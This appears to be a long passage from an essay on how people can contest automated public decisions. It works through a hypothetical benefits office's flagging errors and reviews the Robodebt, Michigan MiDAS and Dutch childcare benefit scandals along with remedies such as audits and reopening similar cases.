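where *τ* is the lowest cut-off, starting from zero, that keeps the share of cases sent within *β*. The rule compares the software with the person, so it does not always pick the cases on which the software is least sure. Suppose the software has a 45% chance of being wrong about a disputed separation and the caseworker a 40% chance. Sending her that file gains five percentage points. If another flag has a 30% chance of being wrong, but she can settle it with a look at an identity number and errs only 2% of the time, sending it gains 28. Sorting by uncertainty alone would put the first file ahead of the second.

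To use the full rule, the office would have to measure how often its caseworkers err on each kind of file. Sorting flags by the software's uncertainty is easier. If caseworkers review 240 flags at random, about 160 will be wrong. Suppose that 200 of the 240 flags on which the software is least certain are wrong. A reviewer who corrects 20% of the wrong flags she reads, as in the earlier example, would then make 40 corrections instead of 32.

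Now suppose that reviewers read the file and write down a provisional answer before they see the score, and that they then correct 60%. This rate is an assumption, but experiments in which people judged first give some reason to expect an improvement.

| How the office picks 240 flags | Wrong flags among them | Corrected at 20% (score first) | Corrected at 60% (file first) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 160 | 32 | 96 |
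| By uncertainty | 200 | 40 | 120 |

Routing increases corrections by a quarter, and the change to the screen triples them. The screen change is also easier to make, because the office only has to hide a number for a few minutes. The office could make 40 of the caseworker's 240 files unflagged ones, so that she can't assume every file was flagged. She would then read 200 flags, about 167 of them wrong, and correct about 100, which is still well above 40 corrections.

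Even in the best cell of the table, 365 eligible people go without their payments, and no reviewer saw the files of 285 of them. The claimant with the brother would almost certainly be one of them. Under the formula the office might have sent her, the software flags scores above 50, and hers is 80. Her score is far from the cutoff because the error is in the rule, not in unclear data. Choosing files by uncertainty sends reviewers to borderline cases and away from errors in the rule itself, so the office should keep some review places for files it picks at random.

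The 485 flags that nobody reads also create a legal problem, because they stop payments without any human involvement. (These are a different set of files from the 485 wrong flags.) They are solely automated decisions and need a statute to authorise them, whatever happens to the other 240.

The formula also assumes that a reviewer is always available. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats reviewers as a queue, so the cost of sending one more case depends on how many are already waiting. It counts both the cost of the review and the cost of holding a case while it waits. A designer has to decide who bears the cost of waiting. If the office stops payment during the wait, the claimant bears it, and a formula that includes only the office's costs will understate the cost of the queue. The paper also notes that feedback arrives only for reviewed cases, which is another reason to review a random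 sample.

Pugnana and colleagues identify a deeper weakness in dividing cases between a model and a person. A patient might have one of four conditions, and telling them apart might take both a vital sign that only the model uses and a medical history that only the doctor uses. Each can narrow the four down to two and then has to guess, so whoever gets the case is right half the time, and no rule for assigning cases does better. If the model asks the doctor for the history and combines it with the vital sign, it is right every time. Real doctors read vital signs too, so the example is extreme, but it suggests that a person can also help by supplying a missing fact instead of deciding the case. The benefits office could ask the claimant herself whether the other adult at her address is her partner.

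### Checking a decision against a written specification

Where the law is clear, an organisation can write it in a form that lets a computer check compliance. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) proposes that every contestable system should come with a formal specification, called a compliance contract. Anyone who contests a decision is in effect asking the organisation to verify that the system kept to the contract in that case. The verification examines what the system did, so nobody needs to understand its inner workings.

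The organisation draws up the contract in stages. Lawyers and developers first list the laws and standards that apply. They then turn each one into a concrete condition, write the conditions in a formal language, and discuss the result with staff and, where possible, with users and regulators. The authors illustrate this with Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. The airline told the German competition authority that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The authority cleared Lufthansa of wrongdoing, but made clear that automation was no excuse. Airlines sell seats in tiers, each dearer than the one before, and the legal concerns about unfair pricing could become two checkable norms:

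1. Cheaper tiers must be fully booked before the airline offers more expensive ones.
2. The prices in a tier must not differ by more than 30% from the average for that tier, route and day over the previous five years.

The second norm shows how much the result depends on the translation. The law forbids abusive prices but doesn't specify 30%. A team that had chosen 20% might have found a violation where this team finds none.

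The benefits office might adopt a norm that a payment can be stopped only if *c* + *p* > 2,000, where *c* is the claimant's monthly income in euros and *p* is her partner's. The claimant earns 900 and has no partner, so *c* + *p* is 900 and the check finds that her suspension breaks the norm. If the team had copied "everyone at the address" from the manual into the norm, the sum would be 2,300 and the suspension would pass. The check detects software that departs from the rule as written, but it also passes decisions that follow a mistaken rule. Welfare advisers should therefore read the norms before the office adopts them. Aler Tubella and colleagues think that if a regulator has approved the contract and the check succeeds, a complaint about legality can be dismissed. That would be unfair to this claimant unless she could also contest the contract.

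The check needs records of the data the software received, relevant events at the time and the model version in use. Keeping these records can conflict with data protection, though the office can sometimes rerun the old decision instead. The method is expected to work best where the rules are clear and concern the system's own behaviour, conditions that an income limit meets fairly well but undue hardship does not.

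They also suggest that checking only contested decisions may be cheaper than checking every one, with the organisation paying the penalty when a check finds a violation. At an office where few people object, this is cheap because most violations never come to light. Adding two incomes takes almost no computation, so the office has no good reason not to do it for all 725 flags before it stops any payment. For rules like this one, checking every decision would do more than any of the routing schemes above, provided that the records show who is a partner.

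### Reasons that people can attack

Some decisions require weighing considerations that no checklist can settle. For these decisions, several research groups are building models out of arguments. The position paper *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes AI agents that lay out their reasoning as a formal structure of arguments, which people can inspect and revise. Arguments in such a structure can support or attack one another, and a fixed formula recomputes the conclusion whenever a person adds an argument or changes the strength of one.

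The formula in Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, works as follows. Every argument has a starting strength *v* between 0 and 1. The combined strength *A* of the arguments that attack it is 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…, and the combined strength *S* of its supporters follows the same pattern. Its final strength is then

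*v* − *v*(*A* − *S*) if *A* is larger, or *v* + (1 − *v*)(*S* − *A*) if *S* is larger

and it stays at *v* if the two are equal. Suppose the argument "stop this payment" starts at 0.5, and its only support is "the household's income is above the limit", with a strength of 0.8. The result is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.9. The claimant adds an attack on the supporting argument: the other earner is her brother, and the statute counts only partners. If this has a strength of 0.9, the supporting argument falls from 0.8 to 0.08, and the case for stopping falls from 0.9 to 0.54.

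Her objection has defeated the only reason for the suspension, but the result is still above 0.5, so an office that stops payments above that level would stop hers. If "stop this payment" had started at 0.2, her objection would have lowered the result from 0.84 to about 0.26. The starting strength is in effect a burden of proof, and somebody has to choose it. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) studies which changes to the starting strengths would produce a desired outcome. In this example, with a start of 0.2 and a cut-off of 0.5, the claimant's objection needs a strength of just over 0.53 to prevent the suspension.

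An office could also accept an objection but give it too little weight to change the decision. If it gave her argument a strength of 0.3, the result would be about 0.65 and her payment would stop. A rule of law shouldn't have a strength of 0.3, since the statute either counts a brother's wages or doesn't. These models are therefore better suited to judging hardship or choosing a patient's treatment than to applying an income limit.

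Dejl and colleagues tested theirs on treatment for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model read four clinical guidelines and wrote general arguments for and against nine treatments, each with a condition stating which patients it applies to. For a given patient, the language model only extracts the facts. The system then drops the arguments that don't apply and computes a score for each treatment. Because the system reuses the general arguments, a correction made for one patient also applies to every later patient who meets the same condition. The researchers call this global contestability.

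No patients took part in the evaluation, which compared scores for 360 invented patients with labels from rules that an oncologist had reviewed. The best version matched 88% of the labels, about the same as language models that read the guidelines and gave a score. Other versions matched as few as 44%, apparently because a flaw in the general arguments affects every patient. In a demonstration, contesting the arguments in a single case raised one version from 80% to 88%. The measure is somewhat lenient, since a score of 0.6 counts as right for both a recommended treatment and one that is only possibly suitable.

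The explanation is faithful in that it shows the arguments the formula used. But a language model chose their starting strengths, and nobody can say why one is 0.8 and not 0.6. Global changes also need some care. If a caseworker wrote that wages don't count when two adults share a surname, she would help the claimant with the brother but also clear many married couples who are over the limit.

### Asking the people affected

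Yurrita et al. (2025) point out that most research on contestable AI is theoretical and rarely asks decision subjects what they need. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a scenario in which a city uses software to find illegal holiday rentals. They wanted help making sense of the decision, support from others, and contact with the officials and third parties involved, rather than having to contest it alone with a form. A system with a clear interface but nobody to call would leave many of these needs unmet.

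Her later work also qualifies her 2023 study of loans, which found no evidence that human oversight made a procedure seem fairer. When she looked more closely, human intervention did have a positive effect, and people's views depended on who the decision-maker was, what type of model the organisation used and where its data came from. She concludes that intervention should mean more than having a person take the final decision. This supports involving people at the earlier points in the table, though her studies measured perceived fairness, not how many mistakes intervention prevented. A workshop summary on Lawfare, an American site about law and security, similarly urges officials who oversee the design of benefits systems to consider the human factor.

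### When the controller gains from its mistakes

All of this invites scepticism, because the controller chooses the participants, pays for the interface and decides what to do with the answers. Each month the benefits office avoids making up to 485 payments that it owes. If it wants to keep that saving, it can consult claimants, install the best available screen and change nothing else. The Amsterdam interviews give this scepticism some support, since the city kept human reviewers largely because the law required it.

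But the objection applies only to mistakes that somebody wants. The office may have misread the statute unintentionally, and a welfare adviser who spotted the error early might have met no resistance. Most of the obstacles in Amsterdam weren't bad motives either. A city that can't alter a supplier's software for three years needs a contract that allows changes, even if its officials mean well. Participation and better tools can correct ignorance, and purchasing conditions can sometimes give officials the power to make changes. But these measures do little when officials know their threshold is too low and prefer it that way.

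For such an office, when a flag takes effect matters more than the design of the caseworkers' screen. Suppose caseworkers read the 240 least certain flags, leaving 485 files unread, of which 285 belong to eligible people and 200 to ineligible ones. If a flag stops the payment, the unread files cost the office nothing, and it withholds 285 payments a month that it owes. If the office has to pay until somebody has read the file, the unread files cost it 200 improper payments a month. Reading them would take about 105 hours at thirteen minutes each, so the office would soon find the money for another caseworker or raise its threshold for flagging.

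The office is unlikely to adopt that rule voluntarily. A legislature could impose it in the statute that authorises the software. A court or regulator could then enforce it without judging the quality of any review, because the payment records show whether the money stopped before anyone opened the file.

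## From single complaints to correcting the whole system

A rule that keeps payments going until someone has read the file doesn't change the manual caseworkers use to assess it. The claimant who lives with her brother could win her challenge and collect her arrears while the office went on counting brothers' wages in everyone else's claims.

### Errors in a case and errors in a rule

A case error is a mistake about one person, such as a wage record that belongs to somebody else. A rule error is a mistake in the instructions that software or staff apply to everyone, such as a wrong definition of a household. The reason for reversing a decision shows which kind of error it was. Finding that a payslip belongs to somebody else helps one claimant, but finding that the statute counts only partners as household members helps everyone who lives with a working sibling or parent. Some rule errors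 look like case errors until somebody counts them. If the software matches wage records to people by name alone, each mix-up seems like an accident, but the method will keep producing them.

Suppose the office stops payments to the 388 eligible people after its caseworker's review, 200 because of the household rule and 188 because of unrelated mistakes. As before, 10% contest the decision and 70% of those win.

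| What the office does after losing | Restored: household rule | Restored: other mistakes | Eligible people still suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays only the people who won | 14 | 13 | 361 |
| Also reopens every suspension based on the household rule | 200 | 13 | 175 |

One successful claimant would be enough to trigger the larger correction. If the office does not change its manual and software, next month it will stop payments to about 200 people in the same position.

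The office also saves money by conceding individual challenges instead of correcting the rule, because 14 concessions cost it 14 payments a month and a correction would cost it 200. If one claimant goes to court, the office can restore her payment before the hearing, so that no judge rules on whether a brother's wages count.

### Australia's averaged incomes

Robodebt, the Australian debt scheme, was a rule error on a national scale. People on working-age benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment for that fortnight depends on what they earned. The scheme's software took a person's yearly earnings from the tax office, divided them evenly across the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported.

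Suppose a student earns A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then claims benefits for the other 13 and correctly reports no earnings. Her yearly total is A$13,000, an average of A$500 a fortnight, so the software would calculate that she had A$500 of unreported earnings in every fortnight on benefits. The department would then ask her to explain the difference. If she didn't answer, or answered unsatisfactorily, it would demand part of her benefits back, usually with a 10% fee. The method worked for people with steady wages, but many recipients did casual work, and their earnings varied from one fortnight to the next.

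Before the scheme, compliance officers examined the files with the largest discrepancies and often asked the recipient and the employer for more information. The scheme removed that step. *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018) reports that only 7% of discrepancies had previously led to a debt. This suggests that a discrepancy alone was weak evidence of a debt, though it doesn't prove that 93% of the later debts were false, since officers had not investigated every discrepancy.

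The government's in-house lawyers were the first to notice the problem. In December 2014, before the scheme began, they advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to cabinet the following March mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal obstacle, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) recounts. So the scheme also lacked an effective check while it was being planned, when it would have been easy to stop.

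Recipients could appeal a debt to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an outside body that could replace the department's decision with its own. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment. Kyrou (2024), the tribunal's president at the time of the later reforms, reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the department found no grounds to challenge the ruling and didn't mention it to the tribunal in later cases. Between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in around 114. It did not publish decisions at this level, so later applicants could not cite them. The department kept using averaging, reasoning that not every tribunal member had rejected it. In May 2018 the department received an internal recommendation not to challenge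 one ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The official who ran the department's internal reviews later admitted that she had never read a key ruling from 2017, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Meanwhile, staff corrected debts one at a time. LSJ's *Bringing robo-debts before the law* reports 500,281 debts by March 2019, of which the department had reduced 57,386 and waived 55,948 wholly or partly. Despite these corrections, the department kept using the method.

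Few people reached the tribunal. They had to go through two internal reviews first, and the department often refused or delayed the formal decision they needed to appeal. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, calculates that one debt in 2,000 reached outside review. Kyrou's roughly 545 decisions would put the figure nearer one in 1,460.

System-wide oversight failed too. In April 2017, a month after Carney's ruling, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded that the scheme met legislative and policy requirements. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that a senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

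Litigation ended the scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court cases, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the Federal Court ruled against the government in a case brought by one recipient. Lawyers had already begun a class action for many others. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024) records that in 2020 the government settled the class action and decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. By Carney's figures, the government had raised 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress, including cancelled and refunded debts, at about A$2.4 billion.

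Refunds did not undo all the harm. In 2017, one former nurse found that the agency had taken A$11,500 from her bank account overnight, even though she had agreed to a payment plan. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed*, she told reporters that she then could not afford medical care for her daughter.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated a more serious accusation, fraud. From October 2013, its software, MiDAS, compared what claimants and employers had reported. When the records differed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer used, and could treat a failure to reply as grounds for finding fraud. The claimant then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the agency could collect the debt from wages and tax refunds.

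Fraud requires an intention to deceive, but a mismatch shows only that two records disagree. No one looked for evidence of intention before the finding took effect. When the agency later reviewed about 22,000 findings that software had made alone, it found that 93% were wrong. A wider review in 2017 found that 85% of such findings were wrong, as were 44% of those in which staff had taken some part. Staff may have caught some errors or simply handled stronger cases, but their involvement did not reliably prevent false accusations.

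Lawyers for unemployed people were among the first outsiders to see the pattern, because client after client brought them the same kind of letter. Individual appeals did little to stop it, because each successful appeal cleared only one person, and many people learned of the accusation only when the agency took their tax refund, after the time for an appeal had passed. Claimants sued in federal court in 2015, and that August the agency stopped letting software make fraud findings alone. In a 2017 settlement, it agreed to review the earlier findings.

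Compensation took longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, three claimants sued on behalf of everyone in their position, alleging that the agency had denied them due process and collected money unlawfully. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek money from the state for violations of Michigan's constitution, without deciding whether the allegations were true. The ACLU of Michigan's *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* interprets the ruling as allowing such claims in most circumstances, though the organisation had filed a brief in favour of that result. The state later agreed to pay 20 million dollars.

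### The Dutch childcare benefits

Australian recipients often won their appeals without changing the rule. Dutch parents accused of childcare benefit fraud went to court and lost.

According to NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020), from 2012 the Dutch tax authorities treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of the childcare cost themselves. The authorities also treated dual nationality as a reason for suspicion. They withdrew the allowance without giving reasons and reclaimed money already paid, so a small mistake on a form could leave a family owing tens of thousands of euros.

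Software played a smaller part than in Australia or Michigan. It helped select applications for checks, but officials demanded the money and judges upheld the demands. Parents had no proper chance to explain themselves before the allowance stopped, and nobody weighed the size of the mistake against the size of the debt. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law did not allow a smaller repayment, and it changed its interpretation only in October 2019. Until then, a parent could contest a demand, get an answer with full reasons and still lose, much as the claimant with the brother would lose before a caseworker who trusted the manual.

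Complaints exposed the problem, but slowly. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman reported on the disproportionately harsh treatment of 232 families, but the authority did not put things right for the other affected families. Journalists and two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept pressing the issue. In Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020), Leijten argues that the authorities systematically missed the warning signs, and that a few bad officials cannot explain this failure.

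In December 2020, a parliamentary committee delivered the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020). Dutch News' *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020) summarises its findings that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the injustice, and that parents had been powerless to fight back. The government resigned the following month. A second inquiry, described in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, concluded in February 2024 that all three branches of government had been blind to their unjust treatment of citizens. According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), many parents were still waiting for effective compensation then, and one couple were still fighting to get their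 children back from foster care.

### What three scandals can show

These cases are well documented because they went badly enough to produce inquiries and lawsuits. They show how a rule error can survive hundreds of successful appeals or years of judicial review, but not how often this happens. When an office corrects its manual after the second complaint, there is no inquiry and little record of the correction. This selection probably also makes courts and parliaments look like the only bodies able to stop a faulty system.

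In a less dramatic case that Carney describes, a senior panel of the Australian tribunal found in 2024 that a recipient's earnings had apparently not been assigned to the right payment fortnights. The department suspended recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly. Carney reports that after similar findings in the United Kingdom, the government refused to change Universal Credit, the main benefit for people of working age, saying that rebuilding it would cost too much. So even welfare agencies differ in whether they apply a ruling to similar cases. The scandals are even weaker evidence about lenders and employers, whose mistakes are harder to prove because no statute defines the right answer.

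### Ways to challenge a system

The cheapest method is to look for patterns in complaints. At the benefits office, 20 people a month contest the household rule. If staff record the ground of each challenge, a simple trigger would be enough, such as reviewing any rule that has led to three reversals in a month. Recording only "upheld" or "rejected" would make the office's 27 mistakes look unrelated.

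Australia has built something similar into its new tribunal. The president must report systemic problems to ministers and agencies. The tribunal must publish decisions with significant legal implications, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. A senior panel can issue rulings that other members must consider, and a separate council can investigate wider faults. Kyrou is confident that these powers would have brought Robodebt before a senior panel soon after the March 2017 ruling. Carney is less optimistic. Agencies have three months to report what they have done about a referral, but nothing guarantees that they will correct the fault. The council declined to hold an inquiry into the first problem referred to it.

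A duty to reopen like cases would go further. An organisation that loses on a ground would have to re-examine every adverse decision that rests on the same ground, without waiting for the people affected to write in. At the office, that would restore 200 payments instead of 14. The usual objection is cost, but that is a weak objection when the office already owed the payments. Finding the cases can be difficult. The Australian department had not tagged its Robodebt cases, so to identify the ones that reached the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. An office that records which version of which rule produced each decision could list the affected cases with one query.

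Reopening past decisions also requires a default for cases that nobody can reconstruct. Australia cancelled even the debts that rested only partly on averaging, though some of the recipients had presumably been overpaid. That seems the right side to err on, because the government had chosen a method that could not distinguish people who had been overpaid from the rest.

Representative complaints let an organisation act for many people at once, as a French human rights group did for Uber's drivers. By gathering many similar accounts of suspension, the organisation can present evidence of a practice rather than of a single case. It also supplies the time and legal knowledge that a person who has just lost her income may lack.

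Audits don't depend on anyone complaining. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), the Australian government's official inquiry, recommended a body with power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability. It also recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman, which is sensible after what happened in 2017. But that duty is harder to enforce than a power to open files. An auditor could have compared a hundred averaged debts with payslips without relying on officials to describe the method accurately.

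Public registers list the automated systems an organisation uses, and their usefulness depends on how specific the entries are. A welfare adviser could spot the error before the first suspension if the entry read "Software adds the wages of everyone registered at the address", but not if it read "Software checks household income". The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme wanted departments to explain their automation in plain language and make the business rules available to independent experts. Australian privacy law requires organisations to disclose certain automated decisions from 10 December 2026 but, on Carney's reading, does not require them to explain how the software works.

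Organisations have to obey court orders, unlike recommendations. Courts are slow and expensive, but they needn't be as slow as they were with Robodebt. Carney recalls a 1977 case about unemployment payments that went through Australia's highest court within months. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court judge who approved the 2020 settlement, who thought the suffering was avoidable. The government could have followed the tribunal's rulings, or appealed against them so that a court could settle the question.

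### Whether individual rights distract from regulation

A sceptic could take the three scandals as evidence that rights to contest are a distraction:

1. Few of the people whom a system wrongs ever use their rights.
2. A successful challenge corrects one decision and leaves the rule in place.
3. A right to challenge makes a bad system look acceptable.
4. Money and attention are limited, so effort spent on individual rights comes at the expense of regulating systems.

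Lawmakers should therefore regulate systems instead. Carney doesn't go this far. He thinks routes for individual grievances are necessary but far from sufficient, and that Australia has restored adequate ones while neglecting systemic harm.

Few people use their rights, as the appeal rates in health insurance suggest, but it takes far fewer people to reveal a faulty rule than to correct every decision made under it. At its height, Robodebt produced about 20,000 debts a week. If one in 2,000 had reached the tribunal, that would have been ten cases a week, and anyone who compared a month's worth could have seen that they raised the same question.

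Successful challenges in Australia and Michigan also left the rule in place, but this was because of the surrounding law and practice. The Australian tribunal kept its rulings private, and the department had no effective duty to apply them to anyone else. A legislature can make such rulings public and create an effective duty to apply them more widely without weakening the individual right to challenge a decision.

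The claim about appearances has some support, since the department used the minority of favourable rulings as a reason to continue. But officials can use any safeguard, including audits, to deflect criticism. The scheme paused in January 2017 and resumed after the Ombudsman reached a favourable conclusion in April. This is a reason to distrust untested safeguards, whether they are appeals or system-wide regulation.

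Only the argument about limited resources, which Huq also raised, would make rights a distraction. It is the least convincing, because a single challenge can reveal what a wider review misses. In March 2017 a tribunal member reviewing one recipient's file saw that averaging could not prove a debt. A month later the Ombudsman, who had examined the whole scheme, cleared it.

Complaints are not always the first sign of a problem. In Australia, the government's own lawyers raised the alarm before there was anybody to complain. Complaints also miss some errors. A Dutch parent with two passports could not know that the authorities had approved, with little scrutiny, a similar application from a parent with one. The 60 ineligible claimants whom the benefits office pays each month have no reason to complain. And an office that corrected only the errors people complained about would tend to help those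 who write good letters. Regulators therefore need to check random samples as well. If an auditor drew 50 of the office's 628 suspensions at random, about 31 would be wrong, and most of those claimants would never have contested the decision.
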